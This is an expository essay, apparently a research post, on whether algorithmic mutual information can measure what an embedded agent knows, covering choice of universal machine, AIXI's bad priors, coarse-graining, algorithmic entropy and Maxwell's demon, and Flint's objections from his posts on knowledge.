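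A definition of knowledge can accept the second outcome, because Flint did not ask for a practical test. Convergence helps such a definition less than it helps a predictor, because the agent's state at one moment is a string of fixed length, and no further data will arrive to outweigh the influence of the choice of universal machine.

Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff's theory supports Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. He argues that the prior predicts well because it dominates other distributions, and that one can construct the same class of priors without fair coin flips, which removes the obvious link to short programs. This objection does not affect the definition of knowledge as the number of bits two strings share, because that definition does not depend on simple hypotheses being more likely to be true.

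The most damaging results concern how an agent acts. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over all environments a program can produce. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine affects AIXI's behavior.

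In one of their constructions, the machine uses the first m bits of each program as a key, xors the agent's first m actions with it, and passes the result to the environment. Every key is equally probable, so AIXI's actions make no difference to the responses it expects from the environment. If AIXI counts only the rewards from the first m steps, it rates all courses of action equally.

Their "dogmatic prior" is worse. It gives most of the probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. While AIXI expects the policy to bring more than a small reward ε, it never deviates, so it never observes evidence against the threat and its belief in the threat stays the same. If the policy predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI would stay at a success rate of one third, although random guessing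 would achieve one half.

Such a machine takes very little to build. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits if ε is 0.01. The interpreter for running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one needs to contain little more than the policy and the value of ε. If the policy is "do nothing", both interpreters can be short. The mutual information between any large memory and its surroundings would then be almost the same on both machines, yet AIXI would behave completely differently on them.

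Leike and Hutter's results count against using a universal prior to decide what to do, but not against using it to measure what an agent knows. A machine that would make an agent act very badly can therefore still be harmless for measurement. A dogmatic agent would learn little about the places it avoided, and the measure should show that on any reasonable machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad prior can permanently prevent AIXI from acting optimally, and adds that extra exploration reduces the problem.

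Müller later gave the universal prior a role that involves no outside observer. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), he proposes that universal induction determines what an agent should expect to experience next in every situation, including those where ordinary physics gives no answer. One example is a dying patient who wants to know whether they will wake up in a computer simulation of themselves. In this theory, the probabilities belong to the agent's own perspective.

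That would answer the complaint that a prior always belongs to an observer, but it would create a serious problem for a theory of embedded agents. Müller starts with the self and derives the external world as an approximate description of the self's experiences. The string w, which describes the world containing the agent, is then no longer among the basic facts with which one could compare the agent's state. Universal induction also requires a universal machine, as before.

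### Is there a natural machine?

One could avoid the problem by showing that all realistic machines nearly agree. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, argue this for entropy in physics, which they define for an individual state using its Kolmogorov complexity. They imagine two computers so different that each needs an interpreter of 12 GiB, or about 103 billion bits, to run the other's programs. Even after compression, these interpreters are far larger than any practical one they know of. Each bit corresponds to 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin of entropy, so the two computers would agree on the entropy of every system to within 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin.

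This difference of 12 GiB is negligible in physics, where an object with an entropy of one joule per kelvin contains about 10²³ bits, but it is enormous for a measure of knowledge, because it is roughly the whole working memory of a laptop. Mutual information can shift by three times the length of the interpreters, so even one-kilobyte interpreters allow a shift of about 25,000 bits. That hardly matters for an agent that shares gigabytes of information with its surroundings, but it is more than a thermostat could know.

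Ebtekar and Hutter's other argument is more useful. They suggest that a realistic machine has a microscopic control head that moves along very long tapes. Such a head is too small to contain a million arbitrary bits, so it could not be Müller's rigged machine or one that stores an agent's encryption key. The laws of nature might then determine which strings are simple. A machine can distort a measurement only through what it contains about the case, so limiting its size limits the distortion, and physical size does not depend on a choice of machine. They acknowledge that the argument is not yet rigorous, and it would still leave many small machines to choose from.

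Müller had tried to find a natural choice of machine by purely mathematical means. He noticed that his rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one using one bit, while the reverse takes about a million. This suggested that unnatural machines are those that other machines need many bits to imitate.

He turned the idea into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one bit, it waits for the rest of the program and may now behave like a different universal machine. Feeding in random bits therefore produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, these shares could serve as weights. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give each string a probability that did not depend on any particular machine.

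Müller proved that the walk never settles. He constructed an infinite sequence of universal machines in which the walk moves from the i-th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. These probabilities multiply to about 0.29, so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least that chance of never coming back. He compared the sequence to a computer virus that keeps producing modified copies of itself.

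The walk does settle on some restricted sets of machines, but Müller showed that there is no unique best set. If every machine in a set that works is changed to apply the same reversible rule to its output, such as swapping all zeros and ones, the new set works just as well. He interprets such a rule as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because nothing in the mathematics favors one set of names. Leike and Hutter consider accepting only machines that have short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but they note that this merely moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

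Müller's argument rules out an exact value for what an agent knows, but it allows an approximate one. As with the code in an agent's memory, a renaming that a short program can undo hardly changes the mutual information. A renaming that turned a patternless 500-bit memory into all zeros would need a program of about 500 bits, because the program would have to contain the memory. The same limit applies when someone first translates a physical state into a string.

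## What must be fixed before a physical agent's knowledge can be measured?

Kolmogorov complexity applies only to strings. Bédard restricts the theory to "digital objects", meaning objects that strings of symbols can describe. A brain or a robot becomes a digital object only when somebody encodes its physical state. Any simple system of labels will do, but whoever does the encoding must first decide which matter belongs to the agent, how precisely to describe it, and which physical states to treat as the same. Physicists use the term "coarse-graining" for dividing the possible states into cells and treating each cell as one state.

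### The boundary of the agent

Suppose an explorer remembers 300 bits about a coastline and has written another 10,000 in a notebook. The agent knows 300 bits if the string a describes only the explorer's brain, and 10,300 if it also describes the notebook.

What the parts of an agent know separately may not add up to what the whole agent knows. If the explorer has memorized the ciphertext of a message encrypted with a one-time pad and carries the key on a card, the agent knows the message only if its boundary includes both the brain and the card. If the boundary also includes the coastline itself, the resulting "agent" knows everything about the coastline because it contains it.

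Ebtekar and colleagues face a similar choice when they define the information available to a predictor. In one example, an AI program reaches the outside world through a command line. They count the connected storage and network devices, along with the program's own code, as part of what it starts with, so a short download command is enough to specify the text of *Hamlet*. Under a definition of knowledge with the same boundary, the program would know everything it could download.

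Someone could also add information through the choice of boundary. Suppose noise has set each of 2,200 magnetic cells in a row to 0 or 1, and let w be any 1,000-bit string. By skipping cells, one can almost certainly find 1,000 that spell out w in order, and define the agent as exactly those cells. The agent would then contain a perfect copy of w, although the row as a whole shares no information with w.

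Levin's law on processing limits this trick. Cutting a region out of a larger system is a form of processing, so it can add no more information than the description of the boundary contains. The boundary around the selected cells takes at least about 1,000 bits to describe. A boundary like "everything inside the metal case" takes very few bits, so choosing it cannot add much knowledge, though it can still leave some out.

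### Precision and the shape of the cells

In classical physics, a position is a number with endless digits, so an exact description of even one particle would usually be infinitely long. To describe a gas with a finite string, Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, divides the space of positions and momenta into a grid and writes 1 for each cell that contains a particle and 0 for each empty cell. The complexity of the gas is the length of the shortest program that prints this string. A short loop can place all the particles if they are evenly spaced, but a typical gas requires separate data for each one.

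The result depends on the grid's resolution. For a typical gas, halving the cells' width in every direction adds about six bits per particle, one for each of its three position and three momentum coordinates. Zurek accepts this dependence without qualification and says only quantum mechanics can fix the cells' size. For N particles, Ebtekar and Hutter describe a standard choice of cells with volume h³ᴺ, where h is Planck's constant.

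Mutual information is less sensitive to resolution than complexity is. If the extra digits in w are noise, they add equally to K(w) and K(w,a), so they cancel in K(w) + K(a) − K(w,a). But they do not cancel if the finer details of the agent and the world are related. For example, a photograph described grain by grain may share millions of bits with the scene it shows, but it shares only a few if it is described by its average darkness alone.

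The boundaries between cells also matter. A memory chip might store 0 as a low voltage and 1 as a high one. If both voltages fall into the same cell, every possible memory gets the same string, and the computer counts as knowing nothing. Describing the computer by its temperature and pressure has the same effect, because a full memory can be as warm as an empty one. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore treat each possible setting of a computer's memory as a separate cell.

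An irregular grid, like the boundary around the selected magnetic cells, could contain information about the world. Zurek proposes counting the description of the grid as part of the description of the state. A grid that contains 1,000 bits of information then adds at least 1,000 bits to the state's description. He argues that much of the freedom in choosing a grid's shape then reduces to the choice of universal machine, but this does not determine the grid's resolution.

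These methods are classical, and extending them to quantum states requires further choices. In *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications*, Mora, Briegel and Kraus review several proposed extensions and note that they are not equivalent. One counts the qubits (quantum bits) in the smallest quantum program that produces a state, which is at most about n for a state of n qubits. Another counts the ordinary bits needed to describe a circuit that prepares the state to a chosen precision, which can grow exponentially with n.

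### Three definitions of entropy for a single state

Thermodynamics offers physical grounds for some of these choices. Its central quantity, entropy, limits how much of a system's energy can do useful work. Ludwig Boltzmann defined entropy as the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a few measured quantities, such as temperature and pressure. J. Willard Gibbs's definition, also standard, applies what is now Shannon's formula to an ensemble, a probability distribution over microscopic states. This entropy is zero for any state the observer knows exactly. Shannon's measure had the same problem with the snapshot in Flint's Game of Life.

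In 1982 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed using K(x) instead, where x is a string that describes the microscopic state to a high but finite precision. This makes entropy a property of the individual state. Zurek gives the example of a glass smashed with a hammer. The pieces are more disordered than the glass was, regardless of how much anyone knows about them.

Zurek wanted a quantity that would tell an observer with incomplete data how much work it could extract. He defined physical entropy as

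H_d + K(d),

where d is the data the observer has recorded and H_d is the Shannon entropy that remains given those data. Imagine 1,000 boxes, each with one particle in its left or right half, and an observer who initially considers all arrangements equally likely. Physical entropy starts at 1,000 bits. If the observer inspects 400 boxes and finds no pattern, the missing information falls to 600 bits, but the record takes 400, so the sum is unchanged. If all 1,000 particles turn out to be on the left, no information is missing and a very short program can replace the record. The sum has then fallen almost to zero, and the observer can extract work by letting each particle expand into the empty half of its box.

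This definition still contains an observer's prior in the term H_d. Ebtekar and Hutter object that the definition is less objective than Bennett's because it depends on measurements.

Gács removed the measurements by fixing the coarse-graining in advance. His entropy is

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x),

where x is the string that labels a cell and π(x) is the cell's volume in the space of positions and momenta. If someone divides a cell into 1,024 equal parts, the volume term falls by 10 bits. For most of the parts, the label becomes about 10 bits more complex, so the sum stays nearly the same. *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* (1994, posted online in 2026) names this reduced dependence on the division into cells as the definition's main advantage over Boltzmann's.

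If the cells are large and defined by temperature, pressure and similar quantities, their labels are short. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate that a hundred such quantities, each specified to a dozen digits, take only a few thousand bits. The volume term therefore dominates, and S is close to Boltzmann's entropy. If the cells are tiny and have equal volume, one can set that volume to 1, and S equals K.

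The volume terms cancel in the mutual information because the volume of a joint cell for the agent and the world is the product of their separate volumes, and so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. S(w) + S(a) − S(w,a) therefore equals I(w:a), and the definition of knowledge requires specifying the cells but not their volumes.

### Why the cells must supply randomness

Ebtekar and Hutter look for cells that make a system's behavior memoryless, or Markovian: given the present cell, knowing the earlier ones would not change the probability of any future cell. Cells that specify a ball's position but not its velocity are not Markovian, because the previous position, together with the present one, shows where the ball is heading. For suitable cells, the probability of moving from one to another is the fraction of the first cell's volume that the laws of physics carry into the second.

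These probabilities are necessary because a simple deterministic law can barely change K. Let f be a reversible law that turns each state x into the next state, f(x). Programs for x and f together are enough to calculate f(x), so K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f). Since f is reversible, a program can also calculate x from f(x). Therefore, up to a constant,

|K(f(x)) − K(x)| ≤ K(f).

If the laws of physics fit into 10,000 bits, applying them once can change the entropy of any system by at most about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin. Melting one gram of ice raises its entropy by about 1.2 joules per kelvin, or more than 10²³ bits.

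Applying the law many times hardly helps. Ebtekar (2021) notes in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* that a program can compute any later state from the initial state, the law and the number of steps. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that stating any duration up to the age of the universe takes fewer than 219 bits, even in Planck units of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

This argument assumes that the laws of nature have short descriptions. Ebtekar and Hutter treat this as a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which they take to mean that a small computer within the universe could run the universe's laws. The known equations of physics are short, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

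In *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015) explained the growth of entropy without randomness. They showed that if the initial state shares no information with the law, the state's Kolmogorov complexity K cannot decrease by more than a constant. They took this to be the source of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system tends not to decrease. Ebtekar and Hutter accept the inequality but reject this interpretation, because K also cannot rise by more than K(f), the complexity of the law, so only an enormously complex law could produce the entropy of melting ice.

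Coarse-graining supplies the missing randomness by leaving out microscopic details that affect what happens next. In a toy system called a multibaker map, for example, the full state consists of a visible cell and an endless row of hidden digits. At each step the row shifts, and the digit that arrives determines where the visible cell moves. The full system is deterministic and reversible because the row preserves a record of past moves. But anyone who describes only the visible cell sees a random walk. If the hidden digits are binary, the cell's complexity can rise by about one bit per step.

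The visible part of this map is exactly memoryless if the hidden digits start random and independent. Ebtekar and Hutter assume that suitable cells exist for realistic systems, but nobody has worked out in general when they do.

The theory therefore needs a probability distribution over the hidden details within each cell, but not over the cells that the agent and the world might occupy. Unlike an observer's prior, the distribution within each cell does not depend on what anyone has seen.

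The choice of cells also determines what counts as forgetting. Because the microscopic laws are reversible, wiping a computer's memory leaves traces of the data in the motion of the surrounding molecules. The information disappears only from a description too coarse to record those traces.

### Maxwell's demon as an embedded agent

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, that could sort the molecules of a gas by speed. The demon would seem to lower the entropy of the gas without doing work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Ebtekar and Hutter treat the demon as a memory that interacts with a system. The demon is then an embedded agent, because its knowledge is part of the physical state whose entropy they calculate.

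Let the system's state x be a patternless string of 1,000 bits. The memory starts blank, written as 0. The table gives all quantities in bits and omits small constants.

| Stage | (memory, system) | K of memory | K of system | K of both | Demon's knowledge of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, x) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| After measuring | (x, x) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
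| After acting | (x, 0) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The demon first copies the system's state into its memory. The total complexity stays at 1,000 bits, because one program can print x twice. The demon then uses its copy to clear the system, for example by flipping each system bit where the memory has a 1. Both steps are reversible, since different starting states always lead to different results.

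The system has now lost all its entropy, and the demon's memory has gained the same amount. The demon has also used up its knowledge, because its memory still describes the system's earlier state but shares no information with its current state.

For a net gain, the demon would also have to clear its memory, going from (x, 0) to (0, 0). A rule that did this for every x would turn 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states into one, so it would not be reversible. A rule made for one particular x could be reversible, but it would have to contain x, and the laws of physics are too simple to contain it. A device that stored the rule would hold another copy of x, which would count toward the total.

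The demon can still get rid of x by passing it to its surroundings as heat. Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat at k_B T ln 2 per bit, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In Ebtekar and Hutter's version, the number of bits is the drop in complexity, not the length of the erased string. For example, a reversible computer could in principle clear 1,000 calculated digits of π from the memory without producing heat by running the calculation backward.

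Ebtekar and Hutter argue that nobody can use knowledge unless it is physically stored, for example in a brain. An outside observer who is certain of x assigns it zero Shannon entropy, which suggests that clearing the memory should use no resources. But if the observer helps to clear the memory, the calculation must include the observer's brain, which contains another copy of x. A demon that cannot interact with that brain cannot use the observer's certainty.

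### How much work a known bit allows

Real agents measure only part of what surrounds them, and they make errors. Let m be the result of such a measurement, which the demon uses to change the system's state from x to y:

(0, x) → (m, x) → (m, y).

By the second law, K(m,x) is at most K(m,y), apart from small fluctuations. Subtracting K(m) from both sides and applying the chain rule gives

K(x) − I(m:x) ≤ K(y) − I(m:y).

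Since I(m:y) cannot be negative by more than a constant, it follows that

K(x) − K(y) ≤ I(m:x).

The demon can therefore lower the system's entropy by at most the number of bits it knows about the system. It reaches this limit if it acts reversibly and uses up everything it knows.

The agent in the earlier worked example knows 300 of the 1,000 bits of w. If w is the state of a physical system, the agent can reduce the system's complexity to 700 bits but no further. The 200 bits in its memory that are unrelated to w do not help.

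Ebtekar and Hutter convert this into work using the algorithmic free energy

F = E − K k_B T ln 2,

where E is the system's energy and K is the complexity of its state. If the energy stays the same, lowering K by 300 bits increases F by 300 k_B T ln 2, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature. The system can later do up to that much work while it absorbs heat from its surroundings. Once the agent has used its knowledge, clearing its 500-bit memory costs at least 500 k_B T ln 2, so it loses more than it gained. An agent with no unrelated bits in its memory could at best break even.

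This gives each known bit a physical use, and the limit applies to one agent and one system on one occasion, whereas an ensemble gives only an average. Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate the difference with a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Judging by the Shannon entropy of the two possibilities, the robot can do about half a charge's worth of work, but it can actually do either a full charge's worth or none. The complexity of its actual state gives the correct amount.

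The same analysis shows that knowledge going out of date eventually leads to extra heat. The total entropy of the memory and the system is K(m) + K(x) − I(m:x), so it rises when the mutual information disappears and nothing else changes. This happens if the system changes by itself before the demon acts, or if something overwrites the memory without interacting with the system.

No program can calculate K, which is a drawback, but Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a more convenient measure of entropy would have a worse one. If a program could prove that particular strings had high entropy by some measure, a short program could search for such a string and print it. Running the short program again would produce a second copy, which could cancel the first in a reversible step, just as the demon's copy cleared the system. The measured entropy would then fall sharply with no compensating rise elsewhere,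 so the measure would violate the second law.

### Who draws the line around the demon?

Ebtekar and Hutter begin with one set of states for the memory and another for the system. The thought experiment provides this division, but Flint's container does not, and their theory gives no rule for where to draw it.

The theory offers a partial check on where the boundary is drawn. If the description left out the demon, the system's entropy would seem to fall from 1,000 bits to zero by itself. Ebtekar and Hutter warn that the second law appears to be violated in this way when a calculation ignores the information in whatever controls a system. An unexplained fall in entropy is therefore a sign that something outside the boundary knew something about what was inside.

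But many different boundaries pass this check, including one around the entire container, which doesn't separate the demon from the gas. The check also depends on the agent using what it knows. An accurate map in a drawer doesn't lower the entropy of anything, so there would be no missing entropy from which to tell that the map is there or where its edges are.

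## Does shared information amount to knowledge?

An accurate map shares information with the coastline even if it stays in a drawer forever. Many other objects also share information with their surroundings, but few people would say that most of them have knowledge. Flint (2021) tested mutual information on such cases in *The accumulation of knowledge*, the series of posts that includes the shipping container example, and concluded that it is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. Flint was discussing Shannon's measure, but the same cases raise the same problem for the algorithmic one.

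### Marks left by light

In Flint's container, the photons that reach the computer's camera also mark its metal case. Varma dismissed these marks because they are noise to an observer who is uncertain about what else affected the light. The algorithmic measure depends on a fact about the marks instead of the observer's uncertainty.

Suppose the scene has a patternless 1,000-bit description, and each bit leaves one mark on the case. If other influences flip 11 percent of the marks at random, a program given the marks needs about 500 more bits to correct the errors, so the case knows about 500 bits of the scene. If they flip half the marks, it knows nothing.

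However, many unreliable marks can together provide a lot of knowledge. Suppose 40 percent of the marks are wrong, but the light leaves 101 marks for each bit. A majority vote among each bit's marks then restores about 98 percent of the scene, and the case counts as knowing more than 850 of the 1,000 bits.

These figures apply only if the string for the case records the marks. If the string gives only the shape and temperature of the case, the case's knowledge falls to almost nothing. The computer's memory is less sensitive to coarse description because engineers keep the voltages for 0 and 1 far apart.

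One commenter on Flint's series accepted that such objects have knowledge. The commenter considered mutual information the right definition, but thought the amount of knowledge depends on the level of description. A rock struck by light from the Earth holds information about human affairs when it is described down to its quantum state, and someone could recover that information by examining the rock for long enough. The same rock holds information about little more than its rough chemical makeup and largest fractures when it is described as an ordinary solid object.

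This reply is consistent, and any use of the algorithmic measure requires a choice of coarse-graining anyway. But it doesn't help with Flint's practical aim of finding out what a machine could act on. Flint would consider switching off a robot vacuum that had unexpectedly acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. A vacuum that had only recorded videos of people would be less worrying, even if the videos contained all the data needed for such an understanding.

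The commenter then proposed that a system can act on a fact if it represents the fact simply enough. Flint answered with the example of a piece of wood carved with the moon's path over many nights. The carvings are a very simple representation, but they are less useful for action than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, even in a more complicated format such as a PDF.

### What a rock knows about itself

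An object is a perfect copy of itself, so I(x:x) = K(x), up to a constant. By this measure, every object, including a rock, has complete knowledge of itself. For the same reason, any region of a larger system knows everything it could know about that system.

This means the formula doesn't detect real self-study. Flint considered a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. Suppose the processor's layout takes a million bits to describe and the memory starts blank. The complexity of the whole computer is about a million bits both before and after the study, because the diagram only repeats the layout, so by the formula the computer has learned nothing about itself.

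The remedy is to compare two separate parts of the computer. The memory shares no information with the processor before the study and about a million bits afterward. The strings for the knower and the known should therefore describe different physical matter.

A part can even contain a nearly complete description of the rest. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) discusses a self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann designed for a grid world similar to the Game of Life. The machine carries instructions for building itself. It follows them to build a second machine, then gives the new machine a copy of the instructions. The instructions are only one part of the machine but share almost all of its information, whereas an ordinary rock has no such part.

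### Maps that are right by luck

Thompson was willing to count a randomly drawn dot on a map as knowledge if it happened to be in the right place, but most philosophical accounts of knowledge exclude such luck. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief but does not know the time. Averaging over possible cases would exclude lucky matches, but Grünwald and Vitányi proved that it leads back to Shannon's measure.

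Two strings alone do not show whether they match by luck or because the processes that produced them were connected. But the algorithmic theory does put a limit on how much information two strings are likely to share by luck. Suppose one process produces a map x with probability P(x), and an independent process produces a coastline y with probability Q(y). If programs can calculate both distributions, the chance that I(x:y) exceeds K(P) + K(Q) + k is at most about 2^−k.

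The proof starts from the universal prior m(x). When a universal machine reads random bits, the first bits spell out a shortest program for P with a probability of about 2^−K(P). The machine can then use the bits that follow to draw a sample from P. Therefore, up to a constant factor,

m(x) ≥ 2^−K(P) P(x),

and the same holds for y and Q. Mutual information is the logarithm of m(x,y) / (m(x) m(y)), up to a constant. Substituting the two bounds into this ratio gives, again up to a constant factor,

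2^I(x:y) ≤ 2^(K(P)+K(Q)) × m(x,y) / (P(x) Q(y)).

We now average over all pairs, weighting each by its probability P(x) Q(y). The weights cancel the denominator and leave the sum of m(x,y), which is at most 1. The average of 2^I(x:y) is therefore at most about 2^(K(P)+K(Q)). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity has probability at most 1/N of reaching N times its average. Setting N = 2^k completes the proof.

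These ideas come from *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026), a 1984 paper that he has since posted online. Levin calls I(x:y) the "deficiency of independence" of two objects. If it is small, two separate processes could have generated them. *Enumerable Distributions, Randomness, Dependence* (2012) explains that the objects are being compared with a pair that is independent but otherwise completely generic. Vereshchagin likewise uses Markov's inequality to turn a bound on an average into a bound on a probability.

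Suppose someone draws a detailed map by flipping coins, and a simple random process shaped the coast. For these two processes, P and Q, K(P) and K(Q) are small, and the chance that the map and the coast share at least 100 bits more than K(P) + K(Q) is less than about one in 10³⁰. We can use this result without knowing P and Q, as long as both have short descriptions. But a single dot on a map with a million squares carries only about 20 bits, which is probably less than K(P) + K(Q), so the bound does not rule out a dot that is in the right place by luck.

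The two processes must also be independent. If a printer makes a million random maps and keeps the one that best fits the coast, this typically gains about 20 bits of shared information. Those bits come from observation rather than luck, because choosing the map requires comparing the maps with the coast.

### Structure with a common source

When two objects share more information than chance can explain, probably either one influenced the other or something else influenced both. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* derives this principle from a model in which simple programs generate objects from their causes. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) gives the example of two T-shirts from different companies with the same sophisticated pattern. Nobody would believe that the designers had come up with it independently.

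If both companies had copied the pattern from a third source, the shirts would have had no contact with each other. Each would still share the whole pattern with the other, and so would count as knowing it.

Shannon mutual information can be zero even when two systems have a common source. For example, two machines might be built to the same patternless 1,000-bit design, in which each bit determines whether one of 1,000 coins is biased toward heads or tails. The machines flip their coins separately, so for anyone who knows the design, the results are independent and their Shannon mutual information is zero. But after many rounds, one machine's results reveal the design, which shortens the description of the other machine's results by about 1,000 bits. The coincidence bound allows for this because K(P) and K(Q) each include the length of the design.

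A simple common pattern has much less effect. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* describes two people who each have to write down 1,000 binary digits and who both write the binary expansion of π, 11001001000011111 and so on. They need not have agreed on the string in advance. A short program prints these digits, so the two strings share little information despite their length. Similarly, if the laws of physics fit into 10,000 bits, two objects can share at most about 10,000 bits through those laws alone. That is negligible for an agent that knows gigabytes, but far more than the 300 bits of the worked example.

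Mathematics could in principle supply much more shared information. Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a universal machine halts when fed random bits, has a short definition. But no program can calculate all its digits, and its first million bits have a complexity of about a million bits. Two rocks inscribed with those million bits would share about a million bits of information without any contact.

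Levin's Independence Postulate, which assumes that no physical process yields much information about such sequences, would rule this out. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) states it for two sequences, one defined by an n-bit mathematical statement and the other located in the physical world by k bits of instructions, such as an internet address. The two share less than n + k + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. Finding a million bits of Omega would therefore take directions almost a million bits long. If the postulate is true, mathematics alone cannot explain why two easily located objects share a great deal of information.

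### Removing the background

Some common pasts are too general to be interesting. The genomes of two unrelated people are very similar because both people are human. To find a closer relationship, *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* uses conditional mutual information:

I(x:y|z) = K(x|z) + K(y|z) − K(x,y|z).

Here z is background information that every program receives as input and that doesn't count toward the program's length. If z describes what human genomes have in common, any information the two genomes still share suggests a closer link, such as recent common ancestors. The same method can exclude shared information about the laws of physics or the digits of π.

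In a grid world, the rule that updates the cells is an obvious choice of background. Doubrovinski conditions on this rule throughout and shows that criteria which leave it out credit an object with information that the rule supplies.

Choosing z is harder for knowledge. If z contains the laws of physics, rocks don't count as knowing physics, but neither do physicists. A biologist who has memorized the common parts of the human genome doesn't count as knowing them if z contains them. Conditioning on z can also increase shared information, as when z contains the key to an encrypted message.

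Choosing z is the same as choosing a universal machine that has z built in. It requires less than a full observer's prior, because the person measuring supplies one string rather than a probability for every state of the world. But unlike an accidental choice of machine, it is likely to affect the result, because people choose a background for its relation to what they are measuring. The paper that gives the genome example accepts this consequence for causes, stating that "causality is a relative concept". A definition of knowledge that relies on conditioning is relative in the same way.

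### Digital abstraction layers

Flint next proposed a rule for choosing the level of description, based on digital abstraction layers. Such a layer groups a system's physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a huge number of ways, but knowing whether each cell is high or low is enough to predict what a computer will do next. Flint also described a giant Game of Life whose large cells each consist of thousands of small ones. Grouping the small-scale states by the picture they form on the large grid works because that picture follows the rules of the game, but grouping them by whether each row contains an odd or even number of live cells does not work.

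Flint then considered defining a region's knowledge as the mutual information between its high-level state and the detailed physical state of the whole system. This definition excludes the marks on the computer's case, which are not part of any high-level state. Flint also expected it to solve the problem of self-knowledge, because a rock has no high-level description of itself, but a computer can store one.

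A system's detailed state s determines its high-level state h, so if the rule for grouping detailed states into high-level ones is simple, I(h:s) is about K(h). A memory full of random coin flips would therefore score at least as high as one of the same size full of maps. Comparing the memory only with things outside it avoids this problem.

Flint's own counterexample still applies after that correction. A computer that stores every image from its camera shares at least as much information with its surroundings as one that turns the images into a model. By Levin's law, processing the images can't add more information than the processing program contains. Replacing the images with a model usually loses some information, because the model leaves out details. Flint found it strange to count that replacement as a loss of knowledge, since the model is what would allow a machine to act.

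### Knowledge as readiness to act

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried to define knowledge by its effect on behavior. In one example, a computer searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first the computer is about equally ready for every possible position of the satellite. As its estimate improves, it commits increasingly to one position and will fail if the satellite is somewhere else.

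Flint turned this dependence into a test. One "kidnaps" an agent partway through its run and puts it in a similar environment, then compares its performance with how it would have done if it had started there. The more its performance drops, the more it had learned about the original environment. A go-kart that plans its turns from camera images will drive badly if someone replaces a right turn with a left turn at the last moment. A cruder go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, so the switch makes no difference. Adding a hard drive that records everything around the crude go-kart doesn't change its behavior, so by this test the recordings add no knowledge.

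In the counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so it fails the test for knowledge, yet anyone who had boarded the ship could have watched the crew draw it. Flint thought it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge.

One commenter objected that Flint was treating similar cases differently, because someone could also retrieve the go-kart's hard drive and find accurate recordings. The commenter distinguished the knowledge a region contains from the knowledge a particular agent can get from it. By the first standard, both the map and the hard drive contain knowledge. Charlie Steiner suggested that people call the map knowledge because they expect others to be able to read it, which depends on the map's surroundings as well as the map itself.

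John Wentworth proposed treating a lack of information as a constraint on action. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. A note whose wording depends on the iron's composition removes that constraint. Wentworth's model requires a set of possible worlds but not their probabilities. It also excludes the accidental map, because a randomly placed dot would have been in the same spot wherever the object was.

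Flint's kidnapping and Wentworth's note both depend on what would have happened if the world had been different. Doubrovinski reached a similar conclusion about self-reproduction, finding that nothing calculated from the observed history alone can show whether a machine was built from its description or simply copied. One has to change the starting pattern and see which changes the offspring inherit. Such a test would separate the explorer's map from the T-shirts, because a different coast would have led to a different map, whereas altering one shirt would not change the other. But somebody has to decide which changes to consider, much as Flint's experimenter had to decide which runs to include.

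### Is shared information necessary or sufficient?

Shared information is not enough for knowledge in the sense Flint wanted. The T-shirts share a pattern without any contact with each other, and the crude go-kart never uses its recordings. One can still call these cases knowledge, as the commenter did with the rock, but then the word no longer distinguishes an agent that has learned something from an object that carries a trace of it.

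There is a stronger case that knowledge requires shared information. Suppose an agent can correctly answer a fixed list of questions that together specify x, such as "What is the first bit?" and "What is the second bit?" A program given the agent's state can simulate the agent's answers and write down x. If simple laws govern how the agent works, the program is short, so K(x|a) is small and the agent shares nearly all of x's information. An agent that can accurately describe a long coastline must therefore share a lot of information with it.

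The argument does not apply to facts that a short program can calculate. Someone who multiplies 384,384 by 20,201 on a calculator learns that the answer is 7,764,941,184, but the two factors already determined it, so the shared information hardly changes. A person who has memorized a million digits of π shares almost no information with them, because the digits contain so little.

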